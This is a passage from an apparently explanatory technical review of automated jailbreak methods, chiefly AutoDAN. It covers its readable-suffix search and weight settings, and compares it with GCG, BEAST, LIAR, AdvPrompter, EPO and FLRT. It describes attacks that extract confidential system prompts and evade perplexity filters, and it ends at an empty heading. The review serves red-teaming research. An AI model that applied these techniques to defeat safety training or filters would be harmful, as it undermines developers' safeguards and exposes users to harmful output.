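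AutoDAN also takes a shortcut in applying Bayes' rule: it computes the likelihood as if the message ended at x, although the suffix will usually continue. In the lighthouse example, "as" might be the start of "as a letter to a friend", but AutoDAN scores it by the reply to the unfinished message "Write a poem about a lighthouse as". A full calculation would average over every possible continuation of the suffix, weighted by its probability. That would take far too many forward passes, so a word whose benefit comes later has to be chosen mainly for its readability.

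### The same formula for whole suffixes and for replies

Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a formula of the same kind from a different starting point. They look for a probability distribution over whole suffixes that makes the target response likely on average but stays close to the suffixes that an ordinary language model would write. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The distribution should maximize

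average log p(target response | request, suffix) − β × KL divergence from the ordinary model

Developers use the same kind of objective to train models to be safe, with a reward for good behaviour in place of the attack objective. The best distribution is

p(suffix) ∝ p₀(suffix | request) × p(target response | request, suffix)^(1/β)

where p₀ is the ordinary model's probability. The readability objective again acts as a prior, and 1/β takes the place of w₂. AutoDAN's weight of 100 corresponds to β = 0.01. At τ = 1, its random draw is the exact solution to this problem for a single token from the shortlist.

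Drawing each token from the best distribution for that token does not amount to drawing the whole suffix from the best distribution over suffixes. The formula for whole suffixes counts the likelihood of the target response once, after the last token, but AutoDAN counts it after every token. AutoDAN therefore favours suffixes that work after each token is added, not only when complete.

Beetham and colleagues note that sampling good suffixes from the ideal distribution is computationally intractable in the worst case, even though its formula is known. Their attack, LIAR, therefore draws many complete suffixes of up to 30 tokens from GPT-2 and keeps whichever works best. It needs no gradients, and the attack objective doesn't influence the words as GPT-2 writes them, whereas AutoDAN uses its computation to steer each word. On average over six victim models, a single LIAR suffix succeeded on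 33% of AdvBench requests, while at least one of 100 succeeded on 79%. Ordinary text thus contains enough working suffixes for unguided sampling to find them after many tries.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood*, start from an earlier probabilistic account of adversarial inputs:

p(adversarial input) ∝ exp(−c₁ × attack loss) × exp(−distance from the original input)

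The constant c₁ sets the strength of the attack. AutoDAN's score fits this pattern if the attack loss is the negative log-probability of the target response, c₁ is 100, and the negative log-probability of the new token replaces the distance. Because of this last substitution, AutoDAN accepts any continuation to which the victim model assigns high probability, whereas a distance would penalize departures from a particular original text.

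Xu and colleagues' main contribution applies the same kind of product to the model's replies rather than to the prompt. They give each reply y a harmfulness score ψ(y) of zero or more and define

π(y) ∝ p(y | input, suffix) × ψ(y)

A reply has a high probability under π if it is both harmful and likely. Raising the logarithm of the average harmfulness of the model's replies has the same gradient as drawing target replies from π and raising their average log-probability. This is because differentiating the logarithm of the average harmfulness gives a weighted sum of the gradients of the replies' log-probabilities. Each reply's weight is p(y | input, suffix) × ψ(y), divided by the sum of those products over all replies, which is its probability under π.

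AutoDAN fixes the target response in advance and uses a product of probabilities to choose the prompt's next token. Xu and colleagues use such a product to choose the target responses. They can't simply sample from π because harmful replies are rare at first, so they build approximate targets by inserting the desired action into replies the model has produced. Their suffix search has no readability objective. It starts from 25 copies of the same token and makes gradient-guided substitutions, much like GCG.

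On AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents (language models that can use software tools), the method led Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to make the attacker's chosen tool call in 75% of cases, compared with 37.5% for GCG. This comparison covers the whole method, including its use of several sampled replies per update, so it does not isolate the benefit of better targets. Mathematically, an attacker could combine the two approaches by using AutoDAN's readability objective for the suffix and drawing targets from an approximation to π.

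## How the suffix grows from left to right

Preliminary and fine selection produce a token for one position. AutoDAN's outer loop repeats them at each position and joins the tokens into a suffix. In Zhu and colleagues' pseudocode, the loop runs as follows.

1. Draw a random token from the vocabulary as the provisional token, and start a list with it.
2. Run preliminary and fine selection. They return two tokens: one drawn at random from the shortlist, and the one with the highest fine score.
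3. If the highest-scoring token is already on the list, go to step 4. Otherwise add it to the list, make the drawn token the new provisional token and repeat step 2.
4. Append the last drawn token to the suffix, re-tokenize the suffix and start the next position.

Zhu and colleagues allowed 500 passes through step 2 in each run. The loop doesn't test whether the suffix is finished. It produces a suffix of one token, then two, then three, and so on, and they kept whichever version had the highest success rate on the training requests.

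Running the selection several times at one position can help because the gradient changes with the provisional token. The first provisional token is random, so the gradient may give a poor estimate for words that would fit the sentence. By the second pass, the provisional token is usually a plausible word, and the estimate should be better for words like it. A token's exact score at that position stays the same across passes, as does the readability half of the shortlisting score, which depends only on the earlier text.

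### Whether the loop always stops

Zhu and colleagues argue that the search must eventually pick a token it has already picked. The shortlist always includes the provisional token, and the exact scores are fixed, so they conclude that the highest-scoring token is never worse than the one from the pass before. A sequence of ever better tokens can't be longer than the vocabulary.

The top score can fall from one shortlist to the next, because AutoDAN's pseudocode carries forward the drawn token rather than the highest-scoring one. Only the drawn token is guaranteed a place on the next shortlist. Suppose that "sentences" scores highest after "in four short" but the draw picks "verses". The gradient at "verses" then produces a new shortlist that must contain "verses" but may leave out "sentences". If no token on the new shortlist scores as well as "sentences" did, the top score falls.

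The loop still stops, because every pass that doesn't end it adds a new token to the list, and the vocabulary is finite. The paper doesn't give this simpler reason, but it follows from the pseudocode. With 32,000 tokens, the loop ends after at most 32,000 passes, which is also the paper's bound. Only the claim of steady improvement fails, and even that holds at a temperature near zero, where the draw always picks the top token.

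AutoDAN moves on when a token recurs, but it appends the last token it drew to the suffix. At a temperature of 1, that may well be a different token.

### Why AutoDAN stores the suffix as text

Users of a hosted model can send it only text, which the model's tokenizer then splits into tokens. If an optimizer appends the token "light" and then the token "house", the text contains "lighthouse", which the tokenizer may encode as a single token. The model would then receive a sequence that the optimizer never scored. AutoDAN avoids building on a mismatched sequence by storing the suffix as text and retokenizing it each time it grows.

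GCG handles the problem by converting each candidate to text and back and discarding any that come back as different tokens, unless all of them do (*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, 2025). AutoDAN keeps the new token, even though its score may be slightly wrong if it merges with the previous token. It then scores the next token with the tokens the model would actually receive as context.

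Neither method necessarily catches merges at the edges of the suffix, where it meets the request or the chat template. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing attacks, finds them by tokenizing the whole conversation at once. In 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidate prompts, its filter caught 2% more impossible sequences than existing implementations did, and these turned up in 94% of the runs. The filter and other tokenization fixes together raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models. AutoDAN would miss such merges too, because its pseudocode tokenizes the request, the suffix and the template separately.

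### Cost

Zhu and colleagues found that AutoDAN needs about four steps per token, where a step is one pass through both selections. This number hardly varied with the length of the suffix, the weights or the victim model. With 512 candidates per step, each token takes about 2,048 exact evaluations. A run of 500 steps would produce about 125 tokens at this rate.

AutoDAN's time per step grows with the length of its suffix. On an A100 graphics processor, GCG with its fixed 20-token suffix took a constant 4.4 seconds per step on Vicuna-7B and 7.5 seconds on Vicuna-13B. AutoDAN was faster than GCG below 20 tokens and slower above 20, and it took twice as long somewhere between 100 and 150 tokens. At 20 tokens it was slightly faster, perhaps because it computes the gradient at only one position.

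On Vicuna-7B, AutoDAN's success rate usually peaked within 50 tokens, or about 200 steps. GCG would take about 15 minutes to run that many steps, and Zhu and colleagues say that AutoDAN reaches its peak in a similar total time.

Other groups have also measured running times. In *AdvPrompter*, Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) report averages of 20 to 23 minutes for a suffix tailored to one request and about six hours for a universal one, with little difference between AutoDAN and GCG. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute*, Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues (2024) report that AutoDAN took over an hour per request on Vicuna-7B, using a different graphics processor.

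When GCG builds a universal suffix, it can save time by starting with one request and adding the others gradually. Zhu and colleagues did not do this with AutoDAN because it writes its tokens in sequence and cannot go back to change them. The first words would have to suit requests that had not yet been added.

### What a fixed beginning gains and costs

AutoDAN doesn't change the earlier words when it adds a new one, so the new word can't spoil them as a swap can in GCG-reg. It evaluates each word in the context of the words before it, which is the same context a reader has at that point. The search is also smaller because AutoDAN chooses from 32,000 tokens at a time instead of from all possible 20-token strings. The attacker doesn't have to fix the suffix's length in advance.

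The drawback is that AutoDAN can never revise an early word, and it chooses each word by looking only one token ahead. Suppose the next word after "Write a poem about a lighthouse" is either "quickly", with a target log-probability of −1.70, or "for", with −1.80, and the two are equally readable. Suppose also that "for children" would reach −1.40, while no continuation of "quickly" gets above −1.65. "For" is the better start, but AutoDAN compares only −1.70 and −1.80. Its weight of 100 turns the difference of 0.10 into 10 points, so the random draw would pick "for" about once in 22,000 tries, and running the whole attack again would rarely help.

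FLRT avoids the problem by inserting, deleting and swapping tokens anywhere in the prompt. An attacker can also keep the left-to-right order but use beam search to extend several partial suffixes at once. Paulus and colleagues tried both beam search and choosing the single best token each time, in a search modelled on AutoDAN. They report that choosing the single best token often led to a poor final suffix, and that beam search improved the results significantly.

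### BEAST and search without gradients

Sadasivan and colleagues built BEAST, a faster attack based on beam search. It starts with k partial suffixes of one token each and extends them as follows.

1. For each partial suffix, draw k different next tokens according to the victim model's own probabilities.
2. Compute the perplexity of the target response after each of the k × k extended suffixes.
3. Keep the k suffixes with the lowest values and discard the rest.

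After 40 tokens, BEAST returns the best suffix of two or more tokens that it found at any length. It computes no gradients and runs the selection only once per position. With k = 15, it scores 225 candidates for each new token, about a ninth as many as AutoDAN.

The score in step 2 has no readability term. The text stays fairly readable only because the candidates come from the victim model's own predictions. Improbable tokens are seldom drawn, but the score doesn't penalize them when they are. A larger k lets in more of them, which makes the attack stronger but slower and less readable. On Vicuna-7B, BEAST succeeded on 66% of requests in 10 seconds with k = 3, and on 98% in 2.65 minutes with k = 15.

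In the lighthouse example, BEAST would keep "for" if it sampled the word and fewer than k candidates scored better. "Children" could then improve the score at the next position. BEAST still can't change a word inside a partial suffix, although it can drop that suffix and keep another. If a word only helps ten tokens later, the suffix containing it would have to stay among the best k until then.

Sadasivan and colleagues compared the two attacks under tight time limits. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of five replies contained no stock refusal phrase. The filter blocked any prompt with higher perplexity than every plain AdvBench request.

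| Vicuna-7B | BEAST | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | 89% | 20% |
| One minute, with perplexity filter | 70% | 14% |
| Two minutes | 96% | 32% |
| Two minutes, with perplexity filter | 70% | 20% |

These figures measure speed more than the quality of a finished suffix. At around four seconds per step and four steps per token, AutoDAN would write only three or four tokens in a minute. The gradient-based baseline in the same paper reached 70% when given more than an hour per request. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, BEAST succeeded on only 12% of requests in two minutes and AutoDAN on only 4%.

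BEAST's results raise the question of whether AutoDAN needs its gradient. Paulus and colleagues argue that token gradients are not crucial, especially for readable suffixes, because readability already rules out most tokens. Their method trains a language model, AdvPrompter, to write suffixes. To make training examples, it draws 48 candidates for the next token from AdvPrompter and scores them exactly, without a gradient. They put the saving over AutoDAN at 40-fold, but that figure is for a single partial suffix. The default is four partial suffixes, which raises the number of candidates per position to 192 and reduces the saving to about 11-fold.

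Before AdvPrompter was trained, this search found worse suffixes than AutoDAN did, and its results matched AutoDAN's only as AdvPrompter learned to propose better words. So the gradient can be replaced, but here the replacement was a model already trained on many successful attacks. The comparison does not isolate the gradient's contribution, because AutoDAN also tested many more candidates.

### Writing a prefix instead

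AutoDAN can also place its text before the request, as a prefix. It still writes from left to right, adding each new token between the unfinished prefix and the request. If the readability objective is otherwise the same, it scores each token only on the text before it, so it no longer measures how well the generated text connects to the request. Only the attack objective takes the request into account. Even so, the prefixes that Zhu and colleagues print tend to end with words that introduce the request. They say that prefixes remain effective but give no separate success rates for them.

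*Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) tested whether position matters for GCG by optimizing its text as a prefix and as a suffix for 100 AdvBench requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. Prefixes succeeded more often than suffixes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (60% against 45%) but less often on Mistral-7B-Instruct (71% against 94%). On the other three models, suffixes led by between 1 and 8 percentage points. Some text also worked after it was moved. On Vicuna-7B, 83% of the prefixes succeeded in their original position and 99% succeeded in at least one of the two positions, though some increase is expected because the second figure allows two attempts. GCG's text was not optimized to be readable, and a readable prefix that leads into the request might not work if it were moved to the end.

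### Extracting a system prompt

The loop also works with a different target response. Companies can turn a general model into a customer-service bot, for example, by giving it a system prompt, which they may want to keep secret. Zhu and colleagues used AutoDAN to make models reveal their system prompts. They removed the harmful request, so AutoDAN wrote the entire user message, and they set the target response to the first 16 tokens of the system prompt.

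The test used system prompts from a public collection, each with an instruction not to share it added at the front. AutoDAN optimized one message on 25 of these prompts, and the message was then tested on 25 others. An attempt succeeded if the reply scored above 0.7 against the system prompt on ROUGE, which measures how much wording two texts share. The success rate was 95.6% on Vicuna-7B and 77.8% on Vicuna-13B, compared with 2% on both for a plain request for the previous instructions.

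The baseline is a single handwritten sentence, so the gap does not show how AutoDAN compares with a person who tries several wordings. The test prompts also resemble the training prompts. In the paper's printed examples, the system prompts open with the same instruction not to share, a sentence of about 20 tokens. If that holds for the whole dataset, the 16-token target was identical for every system prompt, and AutoDAN could tailor its message to an opening that reappeared in the test. Zhu and colleagues also tried 64-token targets, which would extend past the shared sentence, and found no significant difference. But those system prompts would still begin with the same sentence, so the result may not carry over to system prompts that open differently.

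## Setting the weight between attack and readability

AutoDAN balances attack and readability with two weights, w₁ in preliminary selection and w₂ in fine selection. Both multiply the attack objective, while the readability objective has a fixed weight of 1, so raising either one favours the attack. Suffixes don't have to meet a fixed standard of readability. Zhu and colleagues set w₁ to 3 and w₂ to 100. A fairly wide range of settings works on Vicuna-7B, but Llama-2-7B-Chat needed a higher w₂, and the suffixes for it were harder to read.

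### Why there are two weights

The weight w₁ multiplies a gradient entry, and w₂ multiplies an exact log-probability. These quantities can differ greatly in size. In the invented lighthouse example, the gradient entries ranged from 0.1 to 1.5, a spread of 1.4. In the example with tokens A to D, the exact target log-probabilities ranged from −1.80 to −1.76, a spread of 0.04. Weights of 3 and 100 turn these spreads into 4.2 and 4 points, so the two terms have about the same influence relative to the readability scores.

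Using the same weight in both steps would make one of them fail. With a weight of 100, the weighted gradient entries would differ by up to 140 points and outweigh the readability objective, so the stray bracket would rank first. With a weight of 3, the weighted exact log-probabilities would differ by only 0.12 points, and fine selection would choose almost entirely by readability.

Zhu and colleagues chose w₁ = 3 by applying the softmax function separately to the readability scores and the gradient entries of the whole vocabulary, so that each set added up to 1. At w₁ = 3, the shortlisted tokens accounted for more than half of each total. The researchers chose w₂ = 100 because the resulting suffixes were both readable and effective. They tuned both weights on the training requests, not on a separate set.

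### Fixing the shortlist's total probability

A value such as w₁ = 3 has no obvious meaning, so Zhu and colleagues also offer a more intuitive setting. The attacker chooses a target between 0 and 1 for the total probability of the 512 shortlisted tokens, as the victim model predicts them from the preceding text. A high target keeps the most natural words on the shortlist, and a low one makes room for words with large gradient entries. At each step, a binary search finds the w₁ that comes close to the target, starting with a range from 0 to 100,000:

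1. Try the weight in the middle of the range, and find the 512 tokens that would score highest with it.
2. Add up the probabilities of those tokens.
3. If the total is below the target, continue with the lower half of the range. If it is more than 0.01 above the target, continue with the upper half. Otherwise, stop.

The search also stops when the weight changes by less than 0.0001, which takes about 30 halvings. The model doesn't have to run again for each trial weight, because the gradient entries and the probabilities stay the same. Zhu and colleagues call the added computation negligible.

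In the lighthouse example, suppose again that the shortlist has room for two tokens. At weights below about 2.93, the shortlist contains "lines" and "verses", whose probabilities add up to 0.70. Above that, "sentences" replaces "lines" and the total falls to 0.22. Above about 13.6, the bracket replaces "verses" and the total falls to 0.02. The method keeps the total at or above the target where it can. No weight gives a total near 0.4, so a search with that target would end just below 2.93. A search with a target of 0.1 would end just below 13.6.

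This rule ensures that preliminary selection keeps nearly certain tokens, which a fixed w₁ does not guarantee. If "ing" has a probability of 0.97 after "by inject", all other tokens share the remaining 0.03. Any target above 0.03 and up to 0.97 therefore keeps "ing" on the shortlist, however little it helps the attack.

Zhu and colleagues compare the target to p in top-p sampling, where the model draws from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. But AutoDAN's shortlist always has the same size, so the target only changes which tokens are on it. Zhu and colleagues found no significant difference in success or readability between using a target and using a fixed w₁.

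### Varying the weights on Vicuna-7B

In an ablation, Zhu and colleagues varied both settings, the target for the shortlist's total probability and the weight w₂, to find out what each contributes. For each combination, they optimized universal suffixes on 10 requests, tested them on 20 others, and averaged two runs. GPT-4 judged the replies.

The extreme settings switch off one objective in one of the two steps:

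| Setting | Objective switched off | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Target total of 1 | Attack, in preliminary selection | Success almost zero |
| w₂ = 0 | Attack, in fine selection | Success almost zero |
| Target total of 0 | Readability, in preliminary selection | Perplexity above 100 |

The failure at w₂ = 0 is unsurprising, since AutoDAN then samples ordinary text from the shortlist. The failure at a target total of 1 suggests that AutoDAN needs the gradient. In that setting, the shortlist is simply the 512 most probable tokens. Fine selection still looks for the ones that help the attack, but even with that many to choose from, the attack hardly ever succeeded.

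Not every readable attack needs it. BEAST succeeds without gradients, but it searches differently, keeping several partial suffixes at a time and scoring them without a readability term.

The perplexity result supports Zhu and colleagues' explanation of why GCG-reg fails. At a target total of 0, fine selection still rewarded readability, as GCG-reg's exact comparison does, but the shortlist had too few readable tokens. AutoDAN's suffixes for Vicuna-7B had a mean perplexity of 12 in the main experiments, but a perplexity just above 100 would not be unusual for an ordinary prompt, since the median in Zhu and colleagues' sample was 126.

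Between these extremes, the target total made little difference. Zhu and colleagues report that any value from 0.1 to 0.9 gave readable and successful suffixes when paired with a suitable w₂. The choice of w₂ had more influence. Very small values led to low success, very large ones led to unreadable text, and values from 50 to 100 worked best. Within that range, changing w₂ also changed the content and style of the suffixes.

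The weight w₂ determines how much loss of readability a given gain in the attack objective can offset. At the default of 100, a gain of 0.01 in the target log-probability makes up for a token being 2.7 times less probable. The factor is 1.6 at w₂ = 50 and 4.5 at w₂ = 150. These differences add up over a suffix of several dozen tokens.

### The test on Llama-2

Zhu and colleagues used the default weights against Vicuna-7B, Guanaco-7B and Pythia-12B. For Llama-2-7B-Chat they set the shortlist's target total to 0.4 and tried three values of w₂. In each run, they optimized a suffix on one of the first ten AdvBench requests and tested it on the next 25, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives means ± standard deviations.

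| Method | Training success | Test success | Suffix perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 0% | 0% | – |
| GCG | 33.3% ± 57.7 | 11.7% ± 10.4 | 338,283 ± 169,694 |
| GCG-reg | 0% | 0% | 16,693 ± 9,311 |
| AutoDAN, w₂ = 70 | 8.3% ± 28.9 | 10.4% ± 6.2 | 197 ± 220 |
| AutoDAN, w₂ = 100 | 9.1% ± 21.7 | 11.3% ± 6.2 | 225 ± 194 |
| AutoDAN, w₂ = 150 | 30.8% ± 48.0 | 35.0% ± 15.8 | 769 ± 576 |

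Raising w₂ from 70 to 100 barely changed anything. Raising it to 150 tripled both success rates but more than tripled the perplexity, to a mean of 769. That mean is below the threshold of 884 in Zhu and colleagues' filter, but the standard deviation was 576, so some suffixes probably exceeded the threshold. Zhu and colleagues do not report how many attacks on Llama-2 would succeed after filtering.

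The training rates rest on few runs. Zhu and colleagues say that they averaged ten, one for each training request. If each run either succeeds or fails on its single request, the average of ten must be a multiple of 10%, and none of the nonzero training rates is. The standard deviations offer a clue to the actual numbers. If a share p of n runs succeeds, the standard deviation is

√( p × (1 − p) × n / (n − 1) )

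AutoDAN's mean of 30.8% and standard deviation of 48.0 at w₂ = 150 are exactly what four successes in 13 runs would give. GCG's figures match one success in three runs, and those for w₂ = 70 match one in 12. These counts are inferred from the arithmetic, and the paper doesn't report them. The result for w₂ = 100 can't be explained this way, because its standard deviation is too small for any number of runs that each count as a success or a failure.

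If the inference is right, the comparison of training rates is between four successes in 13 and one in three, which says almost nothing about which method is better. The test rates are more informative because each run contributes many requests. AutoDAN at w₂ = 150 leads GCG by 23 percentage points, about three times the standard error with 13 and three runs. That lead is probably real, although three runs of GCG are very few. (Three runs on 25 test requests could not average 11.7%, but three runs on 20 could, so the number of test requests may also differ from the paper's description.)

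Zhu and colleagues conclude that Llama-2 is harder to jailbreak than the other models and that AutoDAN has to give up some readability to jailbreak it. They leave open whether this trade-off is a limitation of AutoDAN. If someone found readable universal suffixes for Llama-2, that would show that it is. They also report that suffixes optimized on several requests did worse on Llama-2 than suffixes optimized on a single request. Zou and colleagues had found the opposite with GCG, and Zhu and colleagues suspect a problem in their own implementation.

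Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024) obtained much higher rates in *COLD-Attack*, where they compared AutoDAN with their own method, which adjusts a continuous version of the whole suffix and converts it to text at the end. On 50 AdvBench requests, AutoDAN's success rate against Llama-2-7B-Chat was 68% when judged by GPT-4 and 92% when measured by a search for refusal phrases. By GPT-4's judgment, GCG also reached 68% and GCG-reg reached 28%, compared with 33% and 0% on Zhu and colleagues' training requests.

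All three methods did better, so a different choice of AutoDAN's weights cannot explain the whole gap. Differences in the experimental setup or the judge's instructions probably contributed. Guo and colleagues' mean perplexity of 152 for AutoDAN is also not comparable with Zhu and colleagues' figures, since Guo and colleagues measured 822 for GCG on Vicuna-7B, while Zhu and colleagues measured 287,884.

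### Whether AutoDAN needs careful tuning

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) write in *Deciphering the Chaos* that AutoDAN "requires careful hyper-parameter tuning" to balance attack and readability. (A hyperparameter is a setting that the researcher chooses rather than one that the search finds.) Their own method has no such balance to set, because it adds readability after the search. It takes a garbled suffix from an improved version of GCG and asks a language model first to interpret it and then to rewrite the whole prompt as ordinary prose. The rewriting lowered perplexity from about 2,000 to about 14.

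On Vicuna-7B, the ablation suggests that the complaint is exaggerated. The target total can be almost anything, and w₂ can vary by a factor of two. However, Zhu and colleagues found a suitable w₂ for each target total, which doesn't show that one w₂ suits them all, so an attacker who changes one setting may have to adjust the other. The boundaries of the good range are also uncertain because each combination was run only twice.

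The complaint is more convincing when the attacker moves to another model. On Llama-2, the most successful weight was 150, which is outside the range that worked best on Vicuna-7B. The default of 100 succeeded on only about one test request in nine. Zhu and colleagues did not test any weight above 150, so the best value for Llama-2 could be higher. Each weight tried requires a new optimization. Paulus and colleagues measured six hours for a universal suffix, and at that rate trying five weights would take more than a day.

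### Keeping candidates at many weights

An attacker can also search with several weights at once and choose among the results afterwards. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) do this in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, though for "dreaming" rather than jailbreaking. Dreaming means finding text that strongly activates some part of a model, such as a single neuron. They argue that the right weight varies too much between neurons, and with the fluency a researcher wants, to be set reliably in advance.

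Their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), scores a prompt t as

L_λ(t) = f(t) − λ × log perplexity(t)

Here f(t) is the quantity to maximize, such as the neuron's activation. The weight λ multiplies the readability term, so a larger λ makes the text more readable, whereas a larger w₁ or w₂ in AutoDAN makes it less readable.

EPO keeps eight 12-token prompts, each with its own value of λ from 0.1 to 10. The values are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so each is about 1.9 times the one before.

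1. For each prompt, compute the gradient of the full score, including the readability term, and shortlist 512 tokens at every position.
2. Make 32 new versions of each prompt by replacing one token with a shortlisted one, for a total of 256 versions.
3. For each of the eight values of λ, keep the version with the highest score. The same version can win for several values.

GCG is the special case with one prompt and λ = 0. The search did substantially worse when it had to keep a different version for each value of λ than when it could keep the same version for several values.

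The search tends to get stuck, so every 30 iterations EPO draws a random λ between 0.667 and 6, keeps the one prompt that scores best at that λ, and discards the others. This makes the collection much worse at first, but within ten iterations it is typically better at every trade-off than before. A run of 300 iterations took about 200 seconds on one GPU.

One of the experiments resembles a small-scale attack objective. Thompson and colleagues looked for prompts that would make Pythia-12B predict the word "dog" next, without allowing "dog" in the prompt. They measured success by the difference in logits, the raw values that a model converts into probabilities, between "dog" and the strongest alternative. A positive difference means that "dog" is the most likely next word. The table lists the scores of four of these prompts for three values of λ.

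| Logit difference | Perplexity | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.58 | 72 | −2.01 | −5.86 | −44.35 |
| 0.97 | 91 | 0.52 | −3.54 | −44.15 |
| 3.24 | 208 | 2.71 | −2.10 | −50.12 |
| 4.57 | 6,718 | 3.69 | −4.24 | −83.55 |

At λ = 0.1, the best prompt is full of stray symbols and has a perplexity of 6,718. At λ = 1, the best prompt has a perplexity of 208, and at λ = 10, it is an almost grammatical phrase about animals that startle people, with a perplexity of 91. Together, such prompts form a Pareto frontier, which means that any prompt that improves on one of them in attack or readability is worse in the other.

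A frontier of prompts that trade effectiveness against readability would suit an attacker who faces a perplexity filter. After one run, the attacker could pick the most effective prompt below the filter's threshold, or the most readable one that still works. AutoDAN has to be run again to get a different balance. Thompson and colleagues suggest that EPO could help attacks evade perplexity filters, but they did not test it on jailbreaks.

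EPO's results also depend heavily on luck. In 60 runs from different random prompts, all targeting a neuron that responds to phrases such as "for example", the highest activation in a run varied from 2.4 to 10.2. Among prompts with a perplexity below about 150, it varied from 0 to 8.6. An attacker would therefore gain a lot by repeating the search, whatever the weights.

Requiring readability also took away EPO's advantage over ordinary text. In another experiment, Thompson and colleagues chose random directions in the model's internal activations and searched for prompts that pushed the activations as far as possible along them. With no limit on perplexity, EPO's prompts did better than the best passages from 100 million tokens of ordinary text. When they kept only EPO's prompts with a perplexity below about 400, those passages did slightly better.

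EPO still needs tuning. Thompson and colleagues write that the settings are very important and that with poor ones the search fails to produce fluent text, though they never compared settings systematically. The weight range from 0.1 to 10 suits an objective about the same size as the log perplexity, and other objectives need a different range or rescaling. For attacks, they shortlisted 32 tokens per position instead of 512, and in their rough experience a smaller shortlist made the search faster but the prompts much less fluent.

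They also concede that AutoDAN's shortlist, which uses the exact readability score instead of its gradient, is probably more reliable than theirs, but they wanted to avoid the extra weight it requires.

Like GCG-reg, EPO replaces one token at a time, which makes two-token words hard to change. Thompson and colleagues suggested allowing insertions and deletions, which FLRT later did. FLRT combines its objectives with fixed weights, and Thompson and Sklar typically set the weight for repeated tokens to 1.8 times the weight for fluency.

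Later work on EPO gets some of its fluency from other models. *ContextBench* (2025) again varies λ over a range and adds two extensions, which Cardoso and colleagues summarize. EPO-Assist regularly uses a language model to generate variations on the current prompts and adds them to the collection. EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens that activate the chosen feature most and has a second model, LLaDA, rewrite the rest. LLaDA fills gaps using the text on both sides, so it can replace both halves of a two-token word at once.

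## Imitating a compliant teacher model instead of forcing an opening sentence

Most of the attacks described so far optimize for a fixed opening, such as "Sure, here is a poem about a lighthouse". Thompson and Sklar call this token forcing. They found that it often fails on models with strong safety training, such as Llama-2 and Phi-3. The loss falls almost to zero, so the model is nearly certain to write the opening, but it then refuses to help. FLRT therefore changes the optimizer's objective.

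### Why forcing the opening fails

Thompson and Sklar attribute some of these reversals to suffixes that contain the words the model is supposed to write. Putting words in the prompt is an easy way to make a model write them, and their optimizer repeatedly produced suffixes that did this. In the lighthouse example, the suffix might come to contain "here is a poem", which the model then repeats. The model can repeat that phrase without then writing the poem, and Llama-2 was particularly likely to reverse after such prompts. By then the loss is so low that it provides little signal for finding a better prompt.

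*AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) later showed the same weakness without an optimizer by writing the opening directly into the model's reply and letting the model continue. This technique, called prefilling, is equivalent to a token-forcing attack with a loss of zero. It got rid of outright refusals, but its success rate was not much higher than GCG's. Many replies stopped after the opening, and others were off-topic, vague or sarcastic.

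The same researchers labelled 800 replies to GCG attacks by hand and found that roughly 90% were failures. Llama-2 mostly refused. Gemma-2, a newer model, rarely refused but almost always gave an incomplete or useless answer. Lowering the loss reduced refusals but increased the other failures by about as much. Automated judges missed many of these failures, and at least one put the success rate on Gemma-2 at nearly 40% when the hand labels showed 10%.

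Token forcing also depends heavily on the exact wording of the target. For one harmful request, Thompson and Sklar found that Llama-3-8B had a 4 × 10⁻⁶ probability of starting its reply with "Here" and an 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ probability of starting with "Sure", which makes "Here" 500 million times more likely. The first-token loss therefore starts at 12.4 for "Here" and 32.5 for "Sure", so an optimizer has to reduce it much more to produce "Sure". When Zhu, Amos and colleagues reran GCG on Llama-3 with "Here" in place of "Sure, here", the final losses were lower and the success rates higher.

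### A teacher that writes the reply

FLRT uses a teacher model, which is a copy of the victim fine-tuned to comply. The teacher receives the plain request and writes the beginning of a reply. The optimizer then looks for a prompt that makes the victim behave like the teacher at each token of that reply. Developers who test their own models may already have a version without safety training that can serve as the teacher.

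Thompson and Sklar give three reasons for imitating a teacher. The victim no longer has to produce one exact wording, which should help the attack generalize. A reply written by a close copy of the victim is also more likely to be something the victim could write. The teacher also supplies a probability for every token it might have used, which gives more information at each position than a single correct token would.

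The method comes from distillation, a standard technique that trains one model, the student, to imitate another by changing the student's weights. Here the victim is the student, and only the prompt changes.

### Matching output probabilities

Write t₁ … t_K for the tokens of the teacher's reply. At each position i, both models predict the next token after the same partial reply, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁. The teacher sees the bare request before it, and the victim sees the request together with the attack text. The loss compares the two predictions:

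output loss = (1/K) × sum over i of XE( p_teacher(· | request, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁), p_victim(· | full prompt, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) )

XE(p, q) = −(sum of p(x) × log q(x) over the vocabulary)

XE is cross-entropy. For a given teacher prediction, it is lowest when the victim gives every token the same probability as the teacher does.

Suppose the teacher has introduced the lighthouse poem and assigns a probability of 0.7 to "The" and 0.3 to "A" as the next word. Token forcing with "The" as the target would push the victim's probability of "The" towards 1. The cross-entropy between the teacher and the victim is lowest, at 0.61, when the victim also assigns 0.7 and 0.3.

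The paper prints the two distributions in the opposite order, with the victim's first. That version would be lowest, at 0.36, when the victim was certain of "The", which is the kind of rigid target that distillation is supposed to avoid. Thompson and Sklar also state that their loss equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence plus a constant, which is true only with the teacher's distribution first. The constant is then the entropy of the teacher's prediction, which the prompt can't change. They therefore probably meant the order above.

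This loss can detect a reversal that token forcing misses. After "Sure, here is a poem about a lighthouse", the victim model might give a high probability to ", but", while the teacher predicts a colon. The cross-entropy at that position is then large, even though the victim has produced the whole opening. The loss covers only the length of the teacher's reply, which in the printed examples breaks off after a few dozen tokens, so it would not penalize a later reversal.

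### Matching internal activations

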